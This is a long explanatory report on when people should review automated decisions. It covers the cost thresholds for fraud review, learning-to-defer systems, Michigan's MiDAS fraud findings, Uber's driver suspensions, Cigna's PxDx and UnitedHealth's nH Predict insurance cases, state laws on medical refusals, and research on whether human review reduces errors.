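Reviewing a payment is cheaper than allowing it when 500 × *p* is more than 5, or when *p* is above 1%. Reviewing is cheaper than blocking when 40 × (1 − *p*) is more than 5, or when *p* is below 87.5%. The infallible analyst should therefore see every payment with *p* between 1% and 87.5%. With no analysts, the bank should allow payments with *p* up to 7.4% (40 / 540) and block the rest.

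The savings from review can be large. If the bank allowed all 5,795 payments flagged in the earlier example, it would lose $400,000 to fraud. Blocking them all would cost $199,800 in wrong blocks. Having an infallible analyst review them all would cost $28,975. (The 200 frauds that the model missed cost another $100,000 in each case.)

Real analysts make mistakes. Suppose an analyst lets through 10% of the frauds they review and wrongly blocks 5% of the honest payments. The expected cost of a review is now

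5 + 0.10 × 500 × *p* + 0.05 × 40 × (1 − *p*) = 7 + 48 × *p*.

On these figures, review is the least expensive option when the probability of fraud is between 1.5% and 37.5%. The upper limit falls much further than the lower limit rises because, when a payment is probably fraudulent, the analyst's most likely mistake is to let a fraud through, which costs more than 12 times as much as a wrong block. For a payment with a 60% probability of fraud, an automatic block costs $16 on average and a review costs about $36.

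A staff shortage narrows the band further. If an analyst could save the bank $15 by spending the same ten minutes on another case, the full cost of a review is $20, including that lost $15.

| Analyst | Cost of a review | Probabilities worth reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| Infallible | $5 | 1% to 87.5% |
| Misses 10% of frauds, blocks 5% of honest payments | $5 | 1.5% to 37.5% |
| Misses 20% of frauds, blocks 10% of honest payments | $5 | 2.2% to 22.8% |
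| Infallible, short of time | $20 | 4% to 50% |
| Misses 10% of frauds, blocks 5% of honest payments, short of time | $20 | 4.9% to 20.5% |

The best order for reviewing cases depends on what happens to those that analysts don't reach. If unreviewed payments go through, as when a hold on a Pix payment expires, a review saves more the likelier the fraud is, so analysts should start with the highest scores. If the software can block payments itself, a review saves most when the probability of fraud is near 7.4%, where allowing and blocking the payment are equally costly.

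The amount matters too. Where a missed fraud would cost $5,000, a review by an infallible analyst is worthwhile from a probability of 0.1%.

This all assumes that the model's probabilities are right. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow's rule assumes complete knowledge of the probabilities, which people rarely have, and cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. Fraud probabilities are particularly hard to check because, as *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) notes, people may only find out that a purchase was fraudulent if nobody declined it. Lenders have the same problem with high-side overrides.

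*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) suggests using random audits to determine which decisions to automate. A firm would automate decisions only in score ranges where completed audits support it, and leave the other cases to analysts. However, audit results can take a long time to come in, and the pattern of fraud may have changed by then.

### Choosing the right analyst

Chow's rule sends a case to a person when the model's confidence is low, regardless of whether the person would do any better. Methods for *learning to defer* also estimate the person's accuracy. In the basic version, the model decides a case if it is more likely to be right than every available analyst. Otherwise, the case goes to the analyst most likely to be right.

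However, if one analyst is better than everyone else at everything, the basic version could send that person the entire queue. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* argues that such an analyst should get only the hardest cases, where colleagues are most likely to make mistakes.

In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), Alves, Leitão and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud detection software company Feedzai, present a system for dividing cases between software and analysts. One model estimates whether a case is fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to misjudge it. An optimiser then assigns a whole batch of cases to minimise the expected cost of mistakes without giving any analyst more than they can handle. The system can learn from ordinary records in which only one analyst has looked at each case, whereas earlier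 methods for teams needed every analyst's opinion on every case.

In tests with teams of nine analysts, the system reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4% compared with the alternatives, though in some scenarios the results were about the same. But the analysts were simulated, because large public datasets of real decisions by several experts don't exist. Alves, Sampaio and Leitão (2023) had released *FiFAR*, a synthetic dataset with 50 such analysts, for the same reason. A simulated analyst's mistakes follow a formula based on the details of the case, which is the kind of pattern the system is designed to detect. The mistakes of a real analyst at the end of a shift may be much harder to predict, so the gain could well be smaller in a real fraud department.

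Some earlier systems train the fraud model to specialise in the cases it will decide itself, at the expense of those it will pass to staff. Alves and colleagues train the fraud model separately, because a specialised model would do badly if staff were absent and it had to decide the difficult cases too.

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) uses disagreement between the fraud model and an AI agent to help decide which cases a person should see. The agent investigates difficult cases with a fixed set of tools for gathering evidence. This could help with cases where the fraud model is confident but wrong, which a band of probabilities would miss, but it won't help if the model and the agent make the same mistake.

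### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, software that could issue fraud accusations, rule on them and start collecting the money. *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how the software worked. One of the agency's contractors had recommended automation partly to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought such findings too punitive for claimants.

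MiDAS compared benefit records with the wages that employers reported for each quarter. If an employer didn't break the wages down by week, the software spread them evenly over all 13 weeks. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost their job and then claimed benefits. MiDAS would record $500 in every week, so the person would appear to have been paid while claiming to be out of work.

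The system then sent claimants a questionnaire about whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. The second question came with a list of possible answers. Anyone who chose "I needed the money" got a finding of intentional fraud, even if they had denied giving false information. So did anyone who didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. MiDAS searched up to six years back, and many questionnaires went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer used. The email alerts didn't mention fraud.

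After a finding of fraud, the agency demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, with interest. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, the system began seizing tax refunds, and the agency could then take money from the person's wages. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, describes people who lost their homes or went bankrupt.

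The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases and that the state had found 93% of those it reviewed to be wrong. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts as 20,965 of 22,427 cases.

The 93% figure is still the one most often quoted, but it covers only the first batch. The final results are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The agency had accused 49,910 people, some of them more than once. It reviewed 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed:

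| How the agency made the finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, these account for about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the total. According to the agency, in most of them the person had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to commit fraud. In those cases, the software had correctly detected an overpayment but was wrong about intent, which it could not assess.

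The extent of the automation was also in dispute. The agency at one point estimated that only about 14.8% of its findings might have been automatic, but its final review classified 64% of the cases as automatic, presumably because it had changed what it counted as automatic.

The US Department of Labor found in November 2015 that Michigan had violated federal law, partly by finding intentional fraud without having staff assess credibility and intent. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency settled a federal lawsuit in February 2017. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes the agreement. The agency committed to reforms it had begun in 2015, when it started requiring trained staff to review every potential fraud case, and agreed to keep delaying collection while an appeal was pending.

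Grant Bauserman brought a separate case in the state courts. He had protested in time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency seized his tax refund anyway and only later accepted that he had done nothing wrong. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the seven justices held that people could seek damages from the state for such violations of due process. The state agreed to pay $20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Only people whose money the state had first taken on or after 9 March 2015 could claim. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reported that 8,205 people were eligible and 3,206 of them claimed.

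Claimants had less success against individual officials. In the federal case brought by Patti Jo Cahoo and others, the district court refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected, because their experiences with MiDAS had differed too much. In June 2023 an appeals court granted immunity to two supervisors (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*). It held that no clearly established law had forbidden the questionnaires and notices in the circumstances of the four remaining plaintiffs, who had been able to appeal before they lost any money. The court did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional. Claims against two contractors were still pending.

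Giving cases back to people doesn't help much if there are too many to review. During the pandemic, the agency's fraud investigations numbered in the millions. An official audit, reported by Michigan Capitol Confidential, found that about 800,000 investigations were still open in December 2022. In nearly 80% of them, the agency had not made the related payments.

### Uber's driver suspensions

From 2018 to 2022, Uber also let its systems temporarily deactivate the accounts of some drivers whom they flagged for possible fraud. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives two examples of the suspected behaviour: taking unnecessary detours to inflate the fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Drivers could earn nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive.

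In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after investigating complaints from 171 French drivers. It handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The authority found that Uber had made fully automated decisions about drivers and hadn't told them enough about the practice, according to the summary in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. European law restricts such decisions when they have serious consequences for a person. The authority's decision also covers drivers with low customer ratings, whose accounts Uber deactivated temporarily, or permanently if the ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked with the Dutch one, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

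Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivations for low ratings. Uber called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number excludes fraud suspensions, which may have been far more common. The authority has not published the number of drivers affected (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*).

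The authority accepts that the violations have ended. Uber has appealed, and as of October 2026 no court had given a final ruling.

### What a reviewer could have caught

Uber and Michigan had less reason to act at once than a bank does with an instant payment. Uber could argue that a driver who cheats one passenger may cheat the next, but it could also have refunded an inflated fare. A persistently low rating builds up over many trips, so there is plenty of time for somebody to review it. Michigan was often pursuing people whose benefits had already stopped.

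A reviewer at Uber could probably have checked many suspected detours against company records, such as the route, the traffic and any complaint from the passenger. It would have been harder to tell whether a driver had accepted a trip without meaning to complete it, because the reviewer would have needed to ask the driver. A low average rating was presumably correct as a calculation, but a reviewer could have looked for malicious ratings and considered whether the driver deserved to lose the account. The published summaries don't give an error rate, so it is impossible to say how many suspensions a review would have prevented.

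Michigan's records are more informative. Partway through its review, the agency published its reasons for reversing 6,872 findings in which staff had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) lists them:

| Reason for the reversal | Share |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over the quarter | 72% |
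| The agency reached the claimant and got new information | 15% |
| Information had arrived after the original decision | 7.5% |
| There was no overpayment | 5% |
| An appeals body had returned the case | 0.5% |

A careful reviewer could have found the cases with no overpayment by checking the calculation, and could have resolved others by contacting the claimant. But nearly three-quarters of the reversals came from averaging wages, a practice the agency had adopted. Staff who decided cases used the same logic trees as the software. To catch these errors, they would have needed the authority to reject averaged wages and the time to get weekly figures from employers, who often didn't cooperate.

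This makes it hard to judge how much the investigators helped. The reversal rate was 44% in the cases they handled and 85% in those decided by computer, but the two groups may have differed from the start. Findings based only on a missing reply were probably more common among the decisions made by computer, and the later review overturned every finding of that kind.

An examiner looked at Patti Jo Cahoo's file and opened a fraud case in May 2014, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She didn't answer, and in May 2015 the agency found that she had committed fraud. It demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. Someone had checked the account 22 times in between, so she may have seen the questionnaire. But her failure to answer wasn't evidence of what she had intended when she claimed the benefits, and the agency had had more than a year to phone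 her and ask.

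## How insurers' staff approve or reject what software recommends

Michigan's software could issue a fraud finding against someone before any employee had looked at the file, but many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Software still prepares many of these refusals, and patients and insurers are now disputing in court how much a doctor has to do before signing one.

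### From treatment to refusal

An insurer can assess a treatment before or after the patient receives it. For expensive or complex care, the insurer often requires *prior authorisation*, meaning the doctor must get its approval before treating the patient. Otherwise the doctor treats the patient and then sends a claim with codes for the diagnosis and procedure. Software checks whether the patient was insured at the time and whether the codes are valid, and a claim can fail on those grounds alone.

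Insurers also decide whether a treatment was *medically necessary*, meaning that this patient needed it under the terms of the plan. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in 2023 that a nurse usually screens the claim and a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, then decides. A patient whose claim is rejected can appeal to the insurer and often, after that, to an independent reviewer.

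The law often requires a clinician to make any refusal on medical grounds, because assessing the patient's condition takes medical training. The insurer, or the employer that funds the plan, also saves money by refusing. Software can usually approve a claim without a doctor because a wrong approval costs the insurer or employer the price of a treatment, while a wrong refusal can leave a sick person without care or with a large bill.

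Requiring a doctor also makes refusals expensive. Former executives told ProPublica that processing one could cost a few hundred dollars. Suppose a review costs $200 and the claim is for $350. The insurer saves $150 if the doctor refuses the claim and loses $200 if the doctor approves it, so reviewing such claims saves money only if doctors refuse more than 57% of them (200 / 350). It was cheaper to pay many small claims without review, which benefited patients whether or not a doctor would have approved the claims.

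### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, found a less expensive way to refuse small claims. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who joined the company in 2010, led a team that listed which diagnoses justified certain tests and procedures. The system, called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares a claim's procedure and diagnosis codes with the list and pays if they match. If they don't, it sends the claim to a medical director, who can refuse a batch with one electronic signature. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that refusing 50 claims took ten seconds.

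According to internal records that ProPublica obtained with The Capitol Forum, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the same refusals would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in the two months. Most of the claims can't have received more than a glance, even if doctors studied a few and signed the rest in bulk.

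Managers made the more important decision earlier, when they chose what to put on the list. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system without checking the patient's file. According to an estimate in an internal presentation, adding the test to PxDx would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna added it. The saving was about $135 per refusal, less than a refusal could cost to process by hand, so the change would probably have lost money if staff had fully reviewed each claim.

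Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test for vitamin D deficiency in 2021 because of persistent bone pain. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. The matching software had no access to the symptoms that justified the test. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor, who had his records, upheld the refusal because they showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

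### Cigna's defence

Cigna's main reply is that PxDx can't deny anyone care because it operates only after treatment. Cigna (2023) said that PxDx applies to about 50 tests and procedures, all fairly cheap, and that doctors in its network shouldn't bill patients when Cigna refuses to pay. Cigna's fact sheet on the process says that the company pays 94% of the claims automatically and that PxDx refusals are less than 1% of its total claims.

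These figures are compatible with ProPublica's. If Cigna also paid 94% of PxDx claims in those two months, the 300,000 refusals would be the other 6% of about five million claims. The percentages show that refusals were a small part of Cigna's business, but they don't measure how carefully its doctors checked them. Reviewing claims after treatment also doesn't protect patients from the cost, as van Terheyden's bill shows.

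Cigna also compares PxDx to the coding checks used by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. It says it will automatically pay a refused claim if the doctor resubmits it with an updated diagnosis code. That makes a mismatch sound like a clerical error, which software could reject by itself, but Cigna wrote to van Terheyden that his test was not "medically necessary". According to ProPublica, Medicare's automatic system stops wrongly coded claims but doesn't refuse them on medical grounds.

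How much the medical directors do is also in dispute. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* reports Cigna's position that a doctor reviews each unmatched claim individually, in groups of no more than 50. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna's lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and say doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information" submitted with the claim. Even by this account, the doctor does not have to open the patient's medical records.

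In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. PxDx is deterministic and uses no machine learning, but like the European bank's cutoff, it can determine the outcome if doctors sign whatever it produces.

### What the court decided about PxDx

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other patients sued Cigna in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. The most important ruling so far is the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so the court did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had signed refusals without reading them.

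The plaintiffs said their Cigna plans required a medical director to determine medical necessity. Cigna replied that, by the plaintiffs' own account, doctors were the ones using the PxDx algorithm. The court found that letting an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan. It let some plaintiffs pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duties under the federal law on employee benefits. Some could also continue with a claim based on California's rule that a competent physician must make refusals based on medical necessity.

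Cigna won on other points. The court dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs hadn't identified plan terms that covered the treatments. It also found that PxDx hadn't processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Kisting-Leung. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx refusal produces a particular kind of letter and that none existed for these three, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary. Kisting-Leung had sued over a system that never handled her claim, which suggests how hard it is for patients to tell what made a decision.

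The main points currently stand as follows:

| Point | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal | Internal records reported by ProPublica | Cigna disputes it, and the court has not decided |
| Doctors signed refusals without opening patients' files | Former Cigna staff | The plaintiffs allege it, and the court has not decided |
| A doctor's click is enough to satisfy the plan | Cigna's reading of the plan | The court rejected it |
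| PxDx processed Kisting-Leung's claim | The plaintiffs' complaint | The court found that it had not |

By August 2026 only two plaintiffs remained, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed that month, the two sides reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They asked the court to set 29 October 2026 as the deadline for the plaintiffs' request to represent other patients. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case about PxDx, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, is under way in Connecticut, and the parties have arranged to question each Cigna witness only once for both cases.

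### nH Predict and the 1% target

Unlike PxDx, which is used to refuse small bills for completed treatment, UnitedHealth's nH Predict affects how long Medicare Advantage insurers pay for patients who are still recovering. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers to provide Medicare coverage. After a stroke or a broken hip, for example, a patient may need weeks of rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility, and the insurer has to decide when to stop paying.

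The tool comes from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought and, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, renamed Home & Community Care in 2024. Potter (2026) writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the software compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient will need. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, relies here largely on reporting by the health news site STAT.

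This kind of prediction is useful for planning, since a family may need to know roughly when someone is coming home. But it is based on what happened to other people. Two patients of the same age with the same fracture may differ in whether they can climb the stairs to their bedroom, and a doctor would have to examine them to find out.

Internal documents reportedly set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. Staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so the target would allow almost no departure from the prediction if it applied to each patient.

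A target for the average would leave more room, but not much. Suppose an employee handles 40 patients with predicted stays of 20 days each, or 800 days in total. The target would allow eight extra days across all 40 patients. If one patient needed two more weeks, the employee would have to find six days to cut from other people's care.

Such a target could turn a prediction into a rule without any change to the software. An employee might be free to disagree with nH Predict in any given case, but couldn't do so often without risking a penalty. Loan officers at the European bank faced similar pressure from their sales targets, but those targets pushed them to get around the model, whereas naviHealth's would have pushed staff to follow it.

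### The Lokken case

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter reports that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family disagreed with the decision to stop and paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that it had used nH Predict to refuse care in breach of its insurance agreements.

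UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the company says the plaintiffs' case starts from a "faulty premise". It wanted the court to look first at whether it had used the tool in place of its medical directors in the named plaintiffs' cases. The court refused to split the case that way.

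The judge had earlier dismissed several state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but allowed the contract claims to proceed. UnitedHealth had said in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the remaining question is whether it kept that promise. As in the Cigna case, the patients' strongest argument so far relies on the insurer's own description of its process.

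On 9 March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce many of the documents that the plaintiffs wanted. These include:

- policies and training materials on claims for skilled nursing care, going back to January 2017
- documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions
- projected savings on this type of care from the purchase of naviHealth
- performance and disciplinary records for the staff, including medical directors, who make recommendations on care after a hospital stay
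- records of the company's AI Review Board concerning nH Predict

UnitedHealth doesn't have to hand over nH Predict's source code, data or rules, or the medical guidelines behind it. The code could show how the tool arrived at 19 days, but the exclusion may matter less than it seems because the training and disciplinary records are more likely to show whether an employee could have given a patient 25 days.

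The court also cited a US Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase suggests the software may have contributed, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of the staff, procedures and targets that came with it. The court used the finding to explain why older documents were relevant, and did not rule on what caused the increase.

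Later filings mostly concern procedure. In May 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) gave UnitedHealth more time to produce the documents. UnitedHealth then asked to add a "filed-rate" defence, which can prevent courts from second-guessing prices a regulator has accepted. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) objected that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. The court allowed the change on 1 September, and its *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. At that point the court had not decided whether UnitedHealth broke its promise.

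### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

The best-known number from the Lokken case, a 90% "error rate" for nH Predict, covers only refusals that patients appealed. As Potter explains, the complaint alleges that about 90% of those refusals were reversed. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would produce 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 were wrong.

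KFF, a health policy research organisation, publishes broader figures for Medicare Advantage. Potter cites those for 2023, when insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorisation decisions and refused 3.2 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals. The table applies both sets of figures to 10,000 refusals, using exactly 80% for KFF's reversal rate and assuming that every appeal was decided correctly.

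| | Lokken complaint | Medicare Advantage, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 20 | 1,200 |
| Reversals | 18 | 960 |
| Refusals nobody appealed | 9,980 | 8,800 |
| Error rate if all of those were right | 0.18% | 9.6% |
| Error rate if all of those were wrong | 99.98% | 97.6% |

The appeal figures alone can't narrow this range. People probably appeal more often when they have a strong case or a doctor willing to help, which would make the reversal rate higher than the true error rate. But some people with the strongest cases may be too ill to appeal.

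A reversal also doesn't always mean the first decision was unreasonable. Cigna says its medical directors overturn refusals when they receive new information showing that a treatment was necessary. But an insurer can uphold a refusal that was wrong, as Cigna did with van Terheyden's first appeal.

The 0.2% appeal rate may not describe Medicare Advantage patients. PBS reported the same rate from federal data on more than 49 million refusals in 2021, but those data cover plans people buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act. KFF reports an appeal rate for Medicare Advantage that is about 60 times as high.

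A better way to find the error rate is to examine a random sample of refusals, including ones nobody appealed. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services did this for a 2022 report. Reviewers looked at requests that large Medicare Advantage insurers had refused during one week in June 2019, and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample provides little evidence about nH Predict, which UnitedHealth began using that July, but it shows that an error rate can differ greatly from a reversal rate.

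Reversal rates for prior authorisation are weak evidence about PxDx, because Cigna uses PxDx to refuse different treatments, at a different stage and for a different reason. In 2023 a congressional committee nevertheless drew a similar inference about PxDx from an 80% reversal rate for prior authorisation. According to ProPublica, the committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, wrote to Cigna that if the rate was at all representative of its commercial plans, PxDx was making people pay for care that their insurance should cover.

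The low rate of appeals still matters because it affects how much a wrong refusal costs the insurer. Cigna once estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. Even if 80% of them won, 96% of the refusals would stand. Cigna says the savings go to its clients, such as employers, and that its medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims. But Muney told ProPublica he was certain PxDx had improved the company's profits.

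### What the laws reserve for a clinician

Several states have responded with laws on software in medical reviews. California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, builds on the state's existing rule that only a competent clinician may refuse coverage on medical grounds. Arizona, Texas and Nebraska passed their laws in 2025. Medicare Advantage has separate federal rules, which Medicare's administrators tightened for coverage starting in 2024.

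| Law | What it says about medical refusals | What the reviewer must consider |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity; a physician or other competent licensed professional must decide | The treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | A medical director must individually review each refusal before the insurer issues it | Independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation |
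| Texas, SB 815 | A reviewer may not use an automated system to make a refusal, "wholly or partly" | The new provision has no list |
| Nebraska, LB 77 | An AI-based algorithm may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care | The ban on sole reliance has no list |
| Federal Medicare Advantage rules | A physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review an expected refusal | The patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes |

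All five laws restrict refusals and leave insurers largely free to approve care automatically. They differ most in how they would treat a doctor who signs whatever the software proposes. Under Nebraska's wording, an insurer could argue that the algorithm wasn't the "sole basis" for a refusal because a doctor also signed it. A batch signature is less likely to satisfy Arizona's law, which requires an individual review and independent judgement. In California, a doctor who looks only at two codes and a coverage policy would struggle to show that they had considered the patient's history.

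Texas appears to have the strictest wording, but its effect depends on what counts as a system "partly" making a refusal. PxDx arguably does so, because it selects the claims and supplies the reason. An insurer could argue that the software only sorts claims and the doctor makes the whole decision. The Texas law allows automated systems for administrative support and fraud detection, so insurers have reason to describe their software in those terms.

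The federal rules come closest to addressing nH Predict. Medicare's administrators said in February 2024 guidance that insurers could use software to help predict how long a patient will need care, but could not end coverage because of the prediction alone. Insurers have to look at the patient's actual condition. State laws do little to help patients like Lokken, since federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves.

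None of these provisions sets a minimum time for a review or limits the number of cases a doctor can sign in a day. Insurers do face deadlines. From 2026, for example, Medicare Advantage plans must answer most ordinary requests for prior authorisation within seven days. This protects patients from delay but gives a short-staffed insurer another reason to hurry its reviewers.

The provisions don't mention targets like naviHealth's either. An insurer could give a physician the patient's full record and the final decision, as the law requires, and still discipline the physician for departing too often from predicted lengths of stay. A regulator might argue that the physician was no longer exercising independent judgement, but would need the insurer's internal records to prove it. Minimum review times would be easier to enforce, although a physician could leave a file open for the required time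 without reading it.

### Property claims that software can pay but not refuse

Some insurers have adopted a similar division though no law requires it. Lemonade, a US company that sells home, renters, pet and car insurance, uses software to pay some straightforward claims within seconds and sends others to employees. In a 2021 statement, the company said it never lets AI reject a claim or cancel a policy, because AI can be unpredictable and biased.

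The arrangement also makes financial sense, since reviewing a small claim that is probably valid costs more than it is likely to save. Paying such claims immediately also pleases customers. A wrong automatic payment does not harm the customer, and an employee may still approve a claim that the software declines to pay.

However, the employee may know that the software did not approve the claim, and could treat that as a reason for suspicion. The customer also has to wait. If an insurer cut its claims staff, some people might give up on small claims before anyone had looked at them, and the insurer would keep the money without having refused those claims.

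## Whether human review improves decisions

The state laws on medical refusals rely on doctors to catch the software's mistakes, but a doctor can also overturn a correct decision. Review reduces errors only if reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce. Researchers have measured both in clinics, courts and a child protection hotline, and to some extent at lenders.

### The condition for review to help

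Suppose software errs in a share *e* of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors but reverses a share *f* of its correct decisions. The error rate after review is

*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The first term covers the errors that the reviewer missed, and the second covers those that the reviewer introduced.

If software has a 5% error rate, it gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer who corrects 40% of these errors fixes 20. If the same reviewer also reverses 3% of the 950 correct decisions, that adds 28.5 errors, and the overall error rate rises to 5.85%. If the reviewer reverses only 1% of the correct decisions, that adds 9.5 errors, and the overall rate falls to 3.95%.

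Review therefore helps only when *c* / *f* is greater than (1 − *e*) / *e*.

| Software's error rate | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to overturn a wrong decision than a right one | Most correct decisions a reviewer can reverse if they catch 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 20% | 4 | 10% |
| 50% | 1 | 40% |

More accurate software is harder for a reviewer to improve on. A reviewer who overturns decisions at random adds more errors than they correct whenever the software is right more than half the time. A firm can improve the reviewer's chances by sending them only doubtful cases, where the software is wrong more often.

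The formula counts every error equally. An insurer that considers a wrong refusal much worse than a wrong payment could reasonably keep a review that prevents enough wrong refusals, even if the review raises the total number of errors.

### When the software is better than the reviewer

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pools 370 results from 106 experiments. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. When they worked together, a person nearly always made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

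The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, adding them made the results worse than the AI's by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
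| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Experiments suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore the AI. This is discouraging for lenders, which often adopt a model because it predicts default better than their staff do. However, most of the experiments used artificial settings. They also all appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they provide little evidence about people reviewing the output of large language models.

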